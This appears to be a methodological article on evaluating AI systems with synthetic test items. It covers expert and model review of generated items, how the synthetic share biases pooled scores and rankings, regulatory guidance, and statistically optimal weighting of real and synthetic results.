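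Three specialists, in radiology, ultrasound and pathology, each reviewed all 1,000 tasks independently, without knowing which ones GPT-4o had passed in an earlier screening. They checked whether each task's instruction was reasonable and clear, whether its answer was correct, and whether it required looking at the image. When they disagreed about keeping a task, a fourth, more senior expert decided. The experts kept 768 tasks and rejected 232, or 23%.

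When reviewers answer separate questions, the builder can see what to repair. Realism should have its own question, because a task can be clear and have a correct answer key even if no doctor would ever face it.

Reviewers should also judge items without knowing where they came from, which is easiest if the builder mixes in some real ones. In *GazeVaLM* (2026), 16 radiologists first diagnosed 60 chest X-rays without knowing that half were synthetic, and only then tried to tell the synthetic images from the real ones. If they had done these tasks in the opposite order, they might have looked for signs of a fake while making their diagnoses.

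When reviewers discuss test questions as they rate them, they can clear up misunderstandings, but the final ratings don't show how often they would have agreed on their own. In *Generating Better Items for Cognitive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Laverghetta and Licato, 2023), four doctoral students rated 400 questions written by GPT-3, mostly in a joint session where they could discuss each question and settle on a rating, and only 92 questions satisfied all four.

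Expert reviewers can repair items as well as reject them. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) generated medical dilemmas with two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. One physician approved, edited or rejected each case, and a second approved or rejected it without seeing the first one's verdict. The physicians rejected 60 of 110 cases, although language models had already refined and checked them. They also edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, changing a median of 42% of the words in the edited descriptions.

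Even approval by two experts doesn't establish that an answer key is correct. Each dilemma has labels that show which ethical values each option promotes or violates. When eight other physicians relabelled the finished cases, pairs of them agreed on 59% of labels on average, and the physicians matched the benchmark's labels 70% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated that value.

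### How many items to review

Suppose a share $p$ of the items is faulty. The chance that $k$ randomly chosen items contain no fault is $(1-p)^k$. The 95% upper limit on the fault rate is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}.$$

If a reviewer finds no fault in 16 items, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is approximately 3/16, or 19%, and exact calculation gives 17%. In Gill and colleagues' DROP test, for example, a sample of 16 looked clean, but about 11% of a larger sample was invalid. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60 clean items, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

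The limit applies only to the set as a whole. If reviewers find no faults in 300 items split equally across ten topics, they have checked only 30 per topic, so up to 10% of the items on any one topic could still be faulty.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only a fraction $d$, the limit becomes about $3/(kd)$. With $d$ = 0.5, 60 items in which reviewers found no faults give a limit of 10% instead of 5%. A builder can estimate $d$ by adding items with known faults, such as a swapped answer key, and measuring the fraction that reviewers find.

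### Ratings, guessing tests and preferences

Reviewers can rate items on a scale, guess whether each is real or synthetic, or compare two items side by side. Ratings are easy to collect, but an average of 4 out of 5 means little unless the same reviewers have also rated real items. A guessing test has a built-in baseline, since random guesses would be right about 50% of the time if half the items are real.

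Baldini, Kushibar and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection*, showed five throat specialists 10 real and 10 synthetic images of the larynx and asked how strongly they agreed that each image was real. The specialists' average AUC, the chance that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen real image a higher rating than a synthetic one, was 0.507, about what guessing would produce. The synthetic images were meant for training a lesion detector, not for testing one, but test builders use the same kind of review.

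The specialists' accuracy, though, was 67%, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the AUC. Its description of the method suggests that accuracy may count only the real images. If so, specialists who called two-thirds of the images real, whether or not they were, would score 67% and still have an AUC near 0.5.

An AUC near 0.5 is weak evidence when it comes from so few images. With ten of each kind, a single specialist guessing at random could get an AUC anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.76, so this test could easily miss a moderate ability to tell the images apart. Five specialists help only partly, because they all saw the same 20 images.

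In other studies experts did better than chance. Radiologists in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) recognised 86% of real X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones, and their pooled votes were right 96.7% of the time. One expert can therefore miss differences that a group would find. Two radiologists in *CAFusion* (2025) correctly classified 57.7% and 61.0% of 385 lymph node images. The paper takes this as a sign that real and synthetic nodes look very similar, but with that many images both results are clearly above chance.

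Reviewers also judge some real items implausible. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists mistook some real X-rays for synthetic ones because the patient had a pacemaker or the image was badly taken. A benchmark builder who removes everything that looks odd to reviewers may therefore remove the unusual cases that make real use difficult. If the review includes real items, the builder can count how many the reviewers reject.

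Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, tested how human generated text seems. They had 11 models write descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), using three prompts. The first gave only basic facts, such as the patient's age, occupation and type of trauma. The second added statements based on what real patients say about themselves. The third also specified how the patient's memories, beliefs, triggers and habits reinforce one another, following a psychological theory. A hundred clinicians, who didn't know which prompt had produced each description, judged 22% of the descriptions from the first prompt to be human-written, 49% from the second and 85% from the third.

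The difference between prompts is large and convincing. But every description in the study came from a model, so the 85% can't be compared with a rate for human-written ones. For the best version from GPT-5.4, no clinician suspected AI, but with only about 50 ratings, the true rate could be as high as 6% by the rule above.

In a side-by-side comparison, reviewers don't have to agree on what a 4 out of 5 means, but the result can't show whether both items are poor. It is also weak evidence of how hard the items are for models. Gill and colleagues' generated questions were easier for models than the human-written ones, although reviewers liked both about as much. People have little experience judging difficulty for models, since a task that is tedious for a person, such as checking a hundred pages for a name, may be trivial for a model. A builder who wants to know how hard an item is for models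 should run several models on it.

### Models as reviewers

Experts are expensive, so many builders have a language model review most of the items. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on their 1,000 sampled tasks with the experts' final decisions:

| | Experts kept | Experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o kept | 564 | 84 |
| GPT-4o rejected | 204 | 148 |

The verdicts matched on 712 tasks, or 71.2%. But two reviewers who each keep most items will often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

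$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The experts kept 76.8% of the tasks and GPT-4o kept 64.8%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e$ = 0.768 × 0.648 + 0.232 × 0.352 = 0.579. With observed agreement of 0.712, κ = (0.712 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579), or about 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some studies instead use Gwet's AC, which estimates chance agreement differently and would be about 0.51 for the same ratings. Agreement figures from two studies are comparable only if both use the same statistic.

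GPT-4o caught 148 of the 232 tasks that the experts rejected (64%), but it also threw out 204 of the 768 that they kept (27%). Its screening reduced the share of bad tasks from 23% to 13%.

GPT-4o then screened the other 8,000 tasks alone and kept 5,654. If 13% of those are bad too, about 730 of the benchmark's 6,422 tasks would fail an expert review. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o kept a larger share of these tasks (71%) than of the sample (65%), and the two groups may differ in other ways.

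Other comparisons have had similar results. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician found factual errors in 6 of 60 items from a synthetic medical training set, and two model judges each found three of the six. With so few errors, each judge's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A strict screen based on one judge's scores would also have rejected 17 of the 50 items the clinician accepted.

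In *Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments* (2025), the model judge's ratings correlated less with those of two human raters (0.45 and 0.39) than the two raters' did with each other (0.66). The paper nevertheless calls the judge's agreement with people comparable to agreement between people. The raters scored only 30 responses, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

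Models can also agree closely with one another and still differ from experts. When two physicians and three models rated the clarity of the simplest PTSD descriptions, the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.94 and the models' was 0.99, but agreement among all five was only 0.75. The two groups apparently applied different standards. Adding a second or third model reviewer would not have revealed this.

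The models did better on a narrower question from the same study. Raters judged whether a text described one factor as influencing another, for example whether avoiding crowds made the patient feel more threatened. Agreement was 0.63 between two clinicians and averaged 0.67 between models and clinicians. Models may be more useful as reviewers when the answer is in the text than when the question calls for an overall judgement of quality.

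### What pupils' answers added to teachers' judgements

A review is much more informative when people or systems then take the test. *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation* (Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, 2025) reports both steps for TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), which runs TIMSS, funded the project. GPT-4o wrote questions in Polish for fourth-graders, and the researchers barely edited them. Five experienced teachers per subject then rated 80 generated questions and 20 original TIMSS ones.

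The teachers caught many concrete mistakes. One question about the sum of 123 and 456 listed the correct answer, 579, twice. Another, about the price of apples and pears, left out the right answer. In a science question about what plants need to survive, all four options were correct.

In mathematics, the experts agreed well on whether a question was correct (Gwet's AC = 0.85) and whether it had exactly one right answer (0.90). They agreed less on whether it was ready to use (0.38) and how attractive it was (0.24). Agreement was lower in science on all four points.

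Teachers considered the original TIMSS mathematics questions ready to use in only 66% of ratings, although experts had already developed and tried out these questions. For the generated questions, the figure was between 46% and 63%, depending on how many examples the prompt contained. Without the TIMSS baseline, a reader might conclude that about half of the generated questions were faulty.

For the field test, the researchers combined 96 TIMSS questions with 96 generated ones. A third of the generated questions came from a simple prompt, a third came from a prompt that asked for harder questions, and the researchers picked the rest from those the teachers had rated favourably. Each of the 1,201 pupils answered only some of the questions. The researchers then flagged questions with unsuitable difficulty, poor discrimination or certain other problems.

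| Questions | Mathematics, flagged | Science, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original TIMSS | 18 of 47 | 19 of 48 |
| Simple prompt | 6 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Prompt for harder questions | 7 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Rated favourably by teachers | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

A flag doesn't always mean a serious fault. Of the 18 flagged TIMSS mathematics questions, 14 had a wrong option that hardly any pupils chose.

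The teachers had predicted the general pattern of difficulty, saying that the generated mathematics questions were more often too easy than too hard and that many of the science questions were too hard. In the field test, 9 of the 48 generated mathematics questions were too easy and 5 too hard, while 13 of the 48 generated science questions were too hard and 5 too easy. Across both subjects, only five TIMSS questions were outside the expected difficulty range.

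The teachers' ratings were less useful for judging individual questions. Four generated questions had negative discrimination, which means stronger pupils were more likely than weaker ones to get them wrong. Three of the four were among the 32 that teachers had rated favourably. No TIMSS question had this problem.

Muszyński and colleagues conclude that the teachers could judge difficulty well, because the science questions they favoured were the best matched to the pupils. But question format could explain much of this. Only 2 of the 16 favoured questions required a written answer, compared with 7 of 16 in each of the other two generated sets. Across the three sets, 9 of the 16 written-answer questions were too hard. The favoured questions also came from earlier prompts, and with 16 questions per group, the differences in the number of flags could be due to chance. The study therefore does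 not isolate the effect of expert selection.

In the field test, the ability measured by the generated questions correlated with the ability measured by TIMSS questions at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. A set of generated questions can therefore measure nearly the same ability as TIMSS questions even when many of them have the wrong difficulty.

Two smaller studies also collected expert ratings and answers. After their strict review, Laverghetta and Licato gave 60 of the GPT-3 questions to 18 people, and these questions did better than human-written ones on most measures of quality. The review may partly explain this result, since the reviewers had rejected more than three-quarters of the questions, but the study didn't test the rejected ones.

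In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues had GPT-4o write a 22-question exam for a university course. Experts gave the questions an average of about 4.5 stars out of 5, but on five questions all 45 students got the same result, so those questions could not separate strong students from weak ones. The paper reports an average discrimination of 0.75 for the other 17, but the values in its table average about −0.13, and ten are negative. The table's values are also hard to interpret because the statistical model combined students' exam answers with the stars they gave each question, so a low value may partly reflect how generously students rated the exam.

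### A plausible set can misrepresent real use

A benchmark builder could take one real message from a patient with a sprained ankle and make a hundred copies, changing only the name. An expert would approve every copy. If an assistant answers 95% of ankle questions well but only 70% of all patients' messages, its score on this set would be about 25 points too high. Reviewing more items wouldn't reveal the problem, because no single item is faulty.

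Less extreme versions of this happen in practice. The PTSD descriptions almost always met the official criteria for the disorder, whichever prompt produced them. But those from the simplest prompt were very similar within each type of trauma, such as combat or a car crash. In the TIMSS study, about 10% of the questions GPT-4o wrote were near-duplicates. The researchers removed those, but pupils' answers showed that four pairs of generated questions still overlapped. Both questions in one pair asked for the area of an 8 cm by 5 cm rectangle. A teacher could approve both without noticing that the second added almost nothing to the test.

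A builder can look for repetition by comparing items. Chandak and colleagues rejected any draft too similar to a case they had already accepted. This makes a set more varied but doesn't make it representative. In the detailed PTSD descriptions, a program gave each part of the theory the same 70% chance of applying to each patient. Real patients need not follow those proportions, and Oren and colleagues say they can't tell from their dataset whether the descriptions match the variety of real cases.

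Checking coverage requires information about the target use. A hospital could sort a few hundred real messages and the synthetic ones by topic, length and urgency, then compare the shares. If 30% of the real messages but only 5% of the synthetic ones are about side effects, the builder can generate more of those or give them more weight. If privacy rules prevent her from seeing the real messages, hospital staff could sort them and give her only the totals. If no records exist, she can at least show reviewers a batch of items together and ask what is missing.

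Even a set with the right topics in the right proportions can be too easy, so the builder also needs results on some real items. Suppose the assistant answers 95 of 100 synthetic messages well but only 28 of 40 real ones. The estimated gap is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 15. Forty real messages are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they are enough to show that the synthetic score is too high.

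## What the ratio of real to synthetic items does to a reported score

An assistant that answers 95 of 100 synthetic messages and 28 of 40 real ones well scores 70% on the real messages, but 88% (123 of 140) if the benchmark's builder pools the two sets. The pooled score also depends on how many synthetic messages the builder generated. At the same success rates, it would be about 84% with 50 synthetic messages and 93% with 500.

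### How the error depends on the synthetic share

With a synthetic share of *s*, the pooled score is expected to be

$$(1-s)\,\mu_{\text{real}} + s\,\mu_{\text{syn}}.$$

When the real items are a fair sample of the target use, $\mu_{\text{real}}=\mu_{\text{use}}$. Since $\mu_{\text{syn}}=\mu_{\text{use}}+\Delta$, the pooled score becomes

$$\mu_{\text{use}} + s\Delta.$$

The error is therefore *s*Δ. In the example, *s* is 100/140, or 0.71, and Δ is 25 points, so the pooled score is about 18 points too high. If the real items are also skewed, there is a further error equal to their gap multiplied by 1 − *s*.

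The formula is exact for any score that is an average over items, such as accuracy. It is only a rough guide for measures such as F1, which combines a classifier's missed cases and false alarms, because the F1 of a mixed set is not the weighted average of the F1 scores for its real and synthetic items. Some benchmarks score each subset separately and give the subset scores equal weight. If such a benchmark has one real subset and one synthetic subset, *s* in the formula is 0.5, even if the synthetic subset has ten times as many items.

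Adding synthetic items makes a score look more precise while moving it away from the system's accuracy on real items. Suppose a system has 62% accuracy on real items and 80% on synthetic ones. With 100 real items, the margin of error is about 9.5 points. Adding 400 synthetic items raises the pooled score to 76.4% and reduces the margin of error to 3.7 points. The interval then runs from about 73% to 80%, well above the true figure of 62%.

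A change in *s* can also look like progress. If the first version of this benchmark is 20% synthetic and the second is 50% synthetic, the same system's score rises from 65.6% to 71.0%.

### When mixing changes the order

Call that system A, and suppose a second system, B, scores 58% on real items and 86% on synthetic ones. A is better in real use, but the pooled scores depend on the mixture:

| Synthetic share *s* | System A | System B |
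|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| 0.2 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| 0.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| 0.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 86.0 |

B overtakes A once *s* exceeds 0.4. In general, if A leads on real items but B has the larger gap, the two systems tie at

$$s^* = \frac{\mu_{\text{use},A}-\mu_{\text{use},B}}{\Delta_B-\Delta_A}.$$

In this example, *s*\* = 4 / (28 − 18) = 0.4. If *s*\* is 1 or more, no mixture puts B ahead. If the two gaps are equal, A leads by the same amount at any share, so mixing does not change the ranking.

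Mixing in synthetic items can shrink the better system's lead well before it reverses the order. At *s* = 0.3, A leads by 1 point instead of 4, and a builder would need roughly 16 times as many items to detect the difference. Synthetic items can also exaggerate the better system's lead when that system has the larger gap.

In Mao and colleagues' comparison of model judges, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro were practically tied at marking students' answers, but Gemini was almost 10 points ahead on synthetic ones. In an equal mixture of the two, Gemini would lead by 4.8 points, and a reader who saw only the pooled scores would probably choose it for grading students.

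### The ratio in training data is a different question

Research on training data contains many recommended ratios of real to synthetic examples, and they disagree widely.

Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025) trained 1,800 image classifiers for *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*. They kept the training set the same size and changed the synthetic share in steps of ten percentage points. Every increase in the real share improved accuracy, and the first 10% of real images helped the most.

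For counting the branches of canola plants, by contrast, the best share of synthetic images was about 88%. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) started with 400 real images and added synthetic ones. Adding seven synthetic images per real image lowered the average error from 1.069 branches to 0.988. With more than about 22 synthetic images per real image, the model did worse than with real images alone.

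The best ratio of real to synthetic data can be uncertain even for a single task. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, Park and Yang (2026) adapted a speech recognition model to air traffic control at Daytona Beach airport. They added synthetic speech to 673 real radio transmissions, testing synthetic shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. The 30% mixture did best, lowering the share of wrong words from 26.1% to 21.9%. But when they repeated the comparison with five random seeds under a slightly different protocol, the average improvement was only 0.9 points, and real data alone did better in two of the five pairs.

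The studies disagree partly because their experiments were designed differently. Wachter and colleagues replaced a real image with each synthetic one, while the other two teams kept all their real data and added synthetic data to it. The content of the synthetic data also matters. Darvishpour and colleagues later used 45 synthetic images for each real one, far beyond the range that had helped before. When they matched the synthetic branch counts to those of real plants, the error was 0.942, lower than at the ratio that had seemed best. However, they calculated the real counts from all their images, including the test images, which may have made this result look better than it should. In *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples*, de Souza and Zanchettin (2025) predicted outcomes from medical tables and found that the effect of the synthetic share also varied between models and datasets. They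 agree with earlier work that there is no established rule.

A benchmark builder can't use these findings to decide how many test items to generate. A training set is good if the resulting model does well on separate test items, which in the first three studies were all real: 288 images of canola, 145 radio transmissions, and test images that Wachter and colleagues took only from the real part of each dataset. Testing on real items showed when synthetic data stopped helping. If the canola test had also been 88% synthetic, the error might have kept falling as the team added more synthetic images, even as the model got worse at counting branches on real plants.

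### A fake-news test with synthetic articles in it

Something like this may have happened in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification* (Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić, 2025), which used a small Llama model to rewrite 338 news articles with false facts. For example, an article about the coronavirus spreading in Illinois became one about falling case numbers. The researchers combined the originals and rewrites with about 2,500 other real and fake articles, and varied the synthetic share of the training data from 0 to 90%.

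A classifier that looked for factual inconsistencies seemed to benefit greatly from synthetic training data. On a test that mixed ordinary and synthetic fake news, its F1 rose steadily from 0.529 with none to 0.695 with 90%. When the team removed the synthetic articles from the test, synthetic training data lowered F1 by an average of 7.1% for conventional classifiers. BERT, a language model often used for classification, scored 0.778 with no synthetic training data, 0.789 with 10% and only 0.432 with 30%.

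Sittar and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns specific to the synthetic articles. This is plausible because every synthetic article was false, so a classifier could label them correctly by recognising Llama's writing, without checking any facts. Recognising Llama's writing does not help a classifier detect a false story written by a person.

The evidence is less clear than this account suggests. The steady rise and the sharp fall come from different classifiers. Five conventional classifiers that used other features got worse on the mixed test too, so synthetic training data didn't generally raise mixed scores. BERT also had the same F1, 0.432, at synthetic shares of 30%, 50% and 90%, which suggests that it was giving nearly every article the same label. That would be a failure of training rather than a gradual loss of skill. The paper doesn't state what share of the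 mixed test was synthetic, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the synthetic articles.

The share of synthetic items in a test can determine whether a change to a system counts as an improvement. Suppose extra training raises a classifier's accuracy on synthetic fakes from 50% to 90% but lowers it on ordinary fakes from 78% to 70%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the score rises from 64% to 80%. If only 10% of the items are synthetic, the score falls from 75.2% to 72%. The score stays the same if one item in six is synthetic.

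### What 27 natural conflicts can support

*EnterpriseRAG*, the test of assistants that answer questions from company documents, does publish its counts. It began with 491 real queries from company logs. Contradictory documents were rare in those logs, so a model wrote passages that contradicted genuine ones. Of the 309 items with conflicting documents, 27 are natural and 282 synthetic, so *s* is 0.91. The synthetic share is even higher among items whose documents lack the answer, where 12 of 227 are natural.

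These counts cover only the documents. A model also helped write the detailed instructions that accompany each query, such as those on formatting the answer and citing sources. An item can therefore contain a real question, real documents and synthetic instructions. A builder who reports a synthetic share should say which part of the item that share refers to.

On average, the 13 tested models detected 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. If the natural conflicts represent the target use, Δ is −3.8 points. The formula then predicts a pooled score about 3.5 points (0.91 × 3.8) below the natural one, which matches the actual pooled score of 32.5%.

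The builders base their claim of equal difficulty on an equivalence test, which is the right kind of test. An ordinary test may find no significant difference just because there is too little data, whereas an equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fall within a range of differences that the researchers consider unimportant. But they set that range at 20 points in either direction. The models' scores for noticing conflicts ranged from 18.5% to 44.3%, and only 18.4 points separated first place from eleventh. Synthetic and natural items could differ by more than that gap and still count as equivalent.

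The same comparison also measured faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the documents support. It averaged 82.7% with natural conflicts and 68.4% with synthetic ones. This 14-point difference was highly significant, but it is still within the generous 20-point limit that the builders set.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow. The analysis compares each model's averages, so the interval seems to reflect mainly how the difference varies between models that all faced the same 27 conflicts. A different 27 could give a different result. For a single model with the average scores, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, so its interval runs from roughly −23 to +15 and fails the builders' own test. Averaging over 13 models reduces this uncertainty, but by much less than 13 independent samples would, because a conflict that one model misses is often hard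 for the others too.

The 27 conflicts make a very large gap, such as 30 points, unlikely, but they can't rule out a gap of 10 points for a particular model. Showing that one model's gap is below 5 points would take about 700 conflicts of each kind, even if the observed difference were zero. The builders give only average differences, so readers can't tell whether the gap varies enough between models to change their ranking.

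### Few experiments vary the mixture in a test

No published experiment seems to change only the synthetic share of a test set and measure the effect on scores and rankings. The closest is *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which compares ways of choosing test questions that lead to different mixtures of subjects. Across comparisons of one model under two methods, the model's typical rank differed significantly in 53.3% of cases in English and 54.4% in Korean. Individual models could change places even when the overall shape of the leaderboard stayed the same. Subject and origin are different properties of an item, but the same arithmetic applies to mixing real and synthetic items, because a pooled score depends on the weight of each group whenever systems have different strengths.

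The missing experiment matters less for accuracy, because the pooled score is an average of the real and synthetic scores, weighted by each type's share of the items. Anyone who has both scores can calculate the result for any mixture. The 82 search queries studied by Rahmani and colleagues, of which 31 are synthetic, would allow this for dozens of search systems. Researchers lack measurements of Δ for many systems on the same task. They would also still need experiments for measures such as F1, and to find out how much chance changes the rankings when the real part of a test is small.

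### Reporting real and synthetic results separately

The simplest remedy is to publish the two scores side by side. For system A, with 100 real and 400 synthetic items, a report could look like this:

| Items | Number | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 62% | ± 9.5 points |
| Synthetic | 400 | 80% | ± 3.9 points |
| Difference (Δ) | | 18 points | ± 10.3 points |

A reader can see that the synthetic items are easier for this system and that the size of the gap is quite uncertain, neither of which the pooled figure of 76.4% would show. If the builder still wants a single number, she can report *s* and the separate scores with it. She can also choose weights that balance the noise in the few real items against the error from the synthetic ones, but that requires an estimate of Δ.

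Scoring real and synthetic items separately can change practical decisions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic and real queries to a system that retrieves pages before answering. The system returned the right page among its first five results less often for real queries than for synthetic ones. Differences in topic don't fully explain the gap, which remained significant in comparisons within the same topic and appeared in six of the seven largest topics. The exception was class schedules, where people typed broad keywords that easily matched the main schedule page, while the synthetic queries were needlessly complicated.

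The study also compared searching by meaning alone with a hybrid that adds keyword matching, which suits the long synthetic queries because they contain many words to match. On the short real queries, the hybrid found the right page 52.7% of the time and took 2.70 seconds per query, while searching by meaning alone found it 54.5% of the time and took 1.57 seconds. A developer who saw only a pooled score that included many synthetic queries might have chosen the slower hybrid for no benefit to users.

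The margins in the table assume that the items are independent. If many synthetic items come from one template or source document, the builder should instead use the effective sample size, which may be much smaller than 400. Generalised linear mixed models, which can treat differences between questions and between systems separately, can also help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used them to analyse the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, such methods can remove Δ only if the analysis also includes real items that are labelled as real.

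### What official bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software before companies can sell it. Its non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that companies describe any synthetic data in a submission, whether for training or testing, and explain how they generated it and why it is fit for its purpose. The section on data doesn't prescribe a ratio of real to synthetic data or a maximum synthetic share, although it does suggest that test data from at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate.

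A British expert group went somewhat further. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, convened it with the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, but the group's conclusions are not official guidance. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's view that evidence for regulators should not usually be purely synthetic, and that a company relying on synthetic data alone would need a very strong justification. The group distinguishes four levels of reliance, from adding synthetic data to an already large real dataset to relying mainly on synthetic data, and thinks reliance should generally decrease as the risk of the device rises. It also suggests that companies collect data after a device goes on sale to settle remaining doubts. These recommendations cover data in tables, not images or free text, so they don't directly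 apply to a test of a medical chatbot.

Guidance on language model benchmarks is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft voluntary practices meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, explicitly leaves out how evaluators should build their own tests and interpret the results.

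A single maximum share for all benchmarks would be hard to justify. Since Δ can't exceed 100 points, a limit of 10% on *s* would keep the error within 10 points even in the worst case, but that is more than the difference between many competing systems. To keep the error within *t* points, a builder needs

$$s \le \frac{t}{|\Delta|}.$$

With a tolerance of 2 points, synthetic items can make up at most 8% of a test if Δ is 25 points, but all of it if Δ is 2 points. A builder can't know the limit for her own test until she has measured Δ on real items.

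## Estimating real performance from few real and many synthetic items

A benchmark builder with 100 real items and 1,000 synthetic ones can ignore the synthetic results, pool all the items, or average the two scores with weights she chooses. Pooling gives the synthetic score a weight equal to the synthetic share of the items, here 0.91, which is too high unless the synthetic gap is close to zero.

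### The best weight for the synthetic score

Let $w$ be the weight on the synthetic score, so that the combined estimate is

$$(1-w)\times\text{real score}+w\times\text{synthetic score}.$$

Suppose there are $n$ real and $m$ synthetic items, and the scores of single items have variance $\sigma^2$ in both sets. The estimate then has a bias of $w\Delta$ as well as random error, and its expected squared error is

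$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+w^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\Delta^2\right).$$

This is smallest where its slope with respect to $w$ is zero:

$$-2(1-w)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+2w\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\Delta^2\right)=0
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
w=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n+\sigma^2/m+\Delta^2}.$$

The squared gap acts like extra noise in the synthetic score, except that generating more items doesn't reduce it.

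For items marked right or wrong, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 if the system gets about half of them right. With 100 real and 1,000 synthetic items, the typical errors (the square roots of the expected squared errors) are as follows:

| Gap Δ | Best weight | Error, real items only | Error, pooled | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.91 | 5.0 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 points | 0.48 | 5.0 points | 4.8 points | 3.6 points |
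| 10 points | 0.20 | 5.0 points | 9.2 points | 4.5 points |

Pooling is the best choice if there is no gap. With a gap of 5 points, it is hardly better than discarding the synthetic items, and with a gap of 10 points, it nearly doubles the error.

At the best weight, the synthetic items improve the estimate as much as $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2/m+\Delta^2)$ extra real items would. The 1,000 synthetic items are therefore equivalent to about 91 real ones if the gap is 5 points and 24 if it is 10. Adding more synthetic items cannot raise this number above $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, which is 100 for a 5-point gap and 25 for a 10-point gap.

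The same formula works for the difference between two systems' scores. Δ becomes the difference between their gaps, and $\sigma^2$ becomes the variance of the item-by-item differences. If the two gaps are similar, synthetic items should get more weight in a comparison than in an estimate of either system's score.

Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, derive a more general version for opinion surveys in which a language model supplies some of the answers. In their example, the human estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the generated estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and the gap is 10 points. The best weight on the generated answers is 0.20, but weighting by random error alone would give them 0.96. Their version also allows correlated errors between the two estimates, which could occur if a builder made synthetic items by editing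 the real ones in the same test.

They also calculate how a gap between people's answers and the model's affects confidence intervals. Suppose 45% of people would answer yes to a question, but the model answers yes 50% of the time. A standard 95% interval based on 100 generated answers contains the true 45% in 81.4% of cases. With 1,000 generated answers, that falls to 10.9%, because the interval is narrower but still centered near 50%.

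### Estimating the gap from the same real items

The formula needs Δ, and the builder has only her 100 real items to measure it with. Her estimate of the gap is the synthetic score minus the real score, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{1000}}\approx 0.052,$$

or about 5 points. A true gap of 5 points could easily look like 0 or 10, and the formula would then give a weight of 0.91 or 0.20.

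Subtracting the estimated gap from the synthetic score doesn't avoid the problem. The result is exactly the score on the real items, so the synthetic items would contribute nothing.

If she puts the estimated gap into the formula for $w$ anyway, the typical error is about 4.4 points when the true gap is 5 points, assuming roughly normal errors. That is below the 5.0 points from real items alone but well above the ideal 3.6. When the true gap is 10 points, the typical error is about 5.3 points, so she would do better to ignore the synthetic items.

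An upper limit on the gap is more useful. If she is confident that Δ is at most 10 points in either direction, she can use the weight for 10 points, 0.20. For any true gap within that limit, her expected squared error is lower than with real items alone. If the true gap is 5 points, the typical error is 4.1 points. The limit has to come from other evidence, such as an earlier and larger comparison on the same task. That limit may not hold for a new system, since gaps can vary a lot between systems, as they did among the four model judges in *RealMath-Eval*.

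### Generating more members of a small group

Synthetic items can help most where real ones are scarcest. If a test set contains only ten people from a minority group, the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of about 16 points. With 1,000 synthetic members of the group and a gap of 10 points between synthetic and real accuracy, the best weight on the synthetic result is 0.71, and the typical error falls to 8.5 points. That gap would be serious in a large test, but it is tolerable here because the estimate from ten real people is so noisy.

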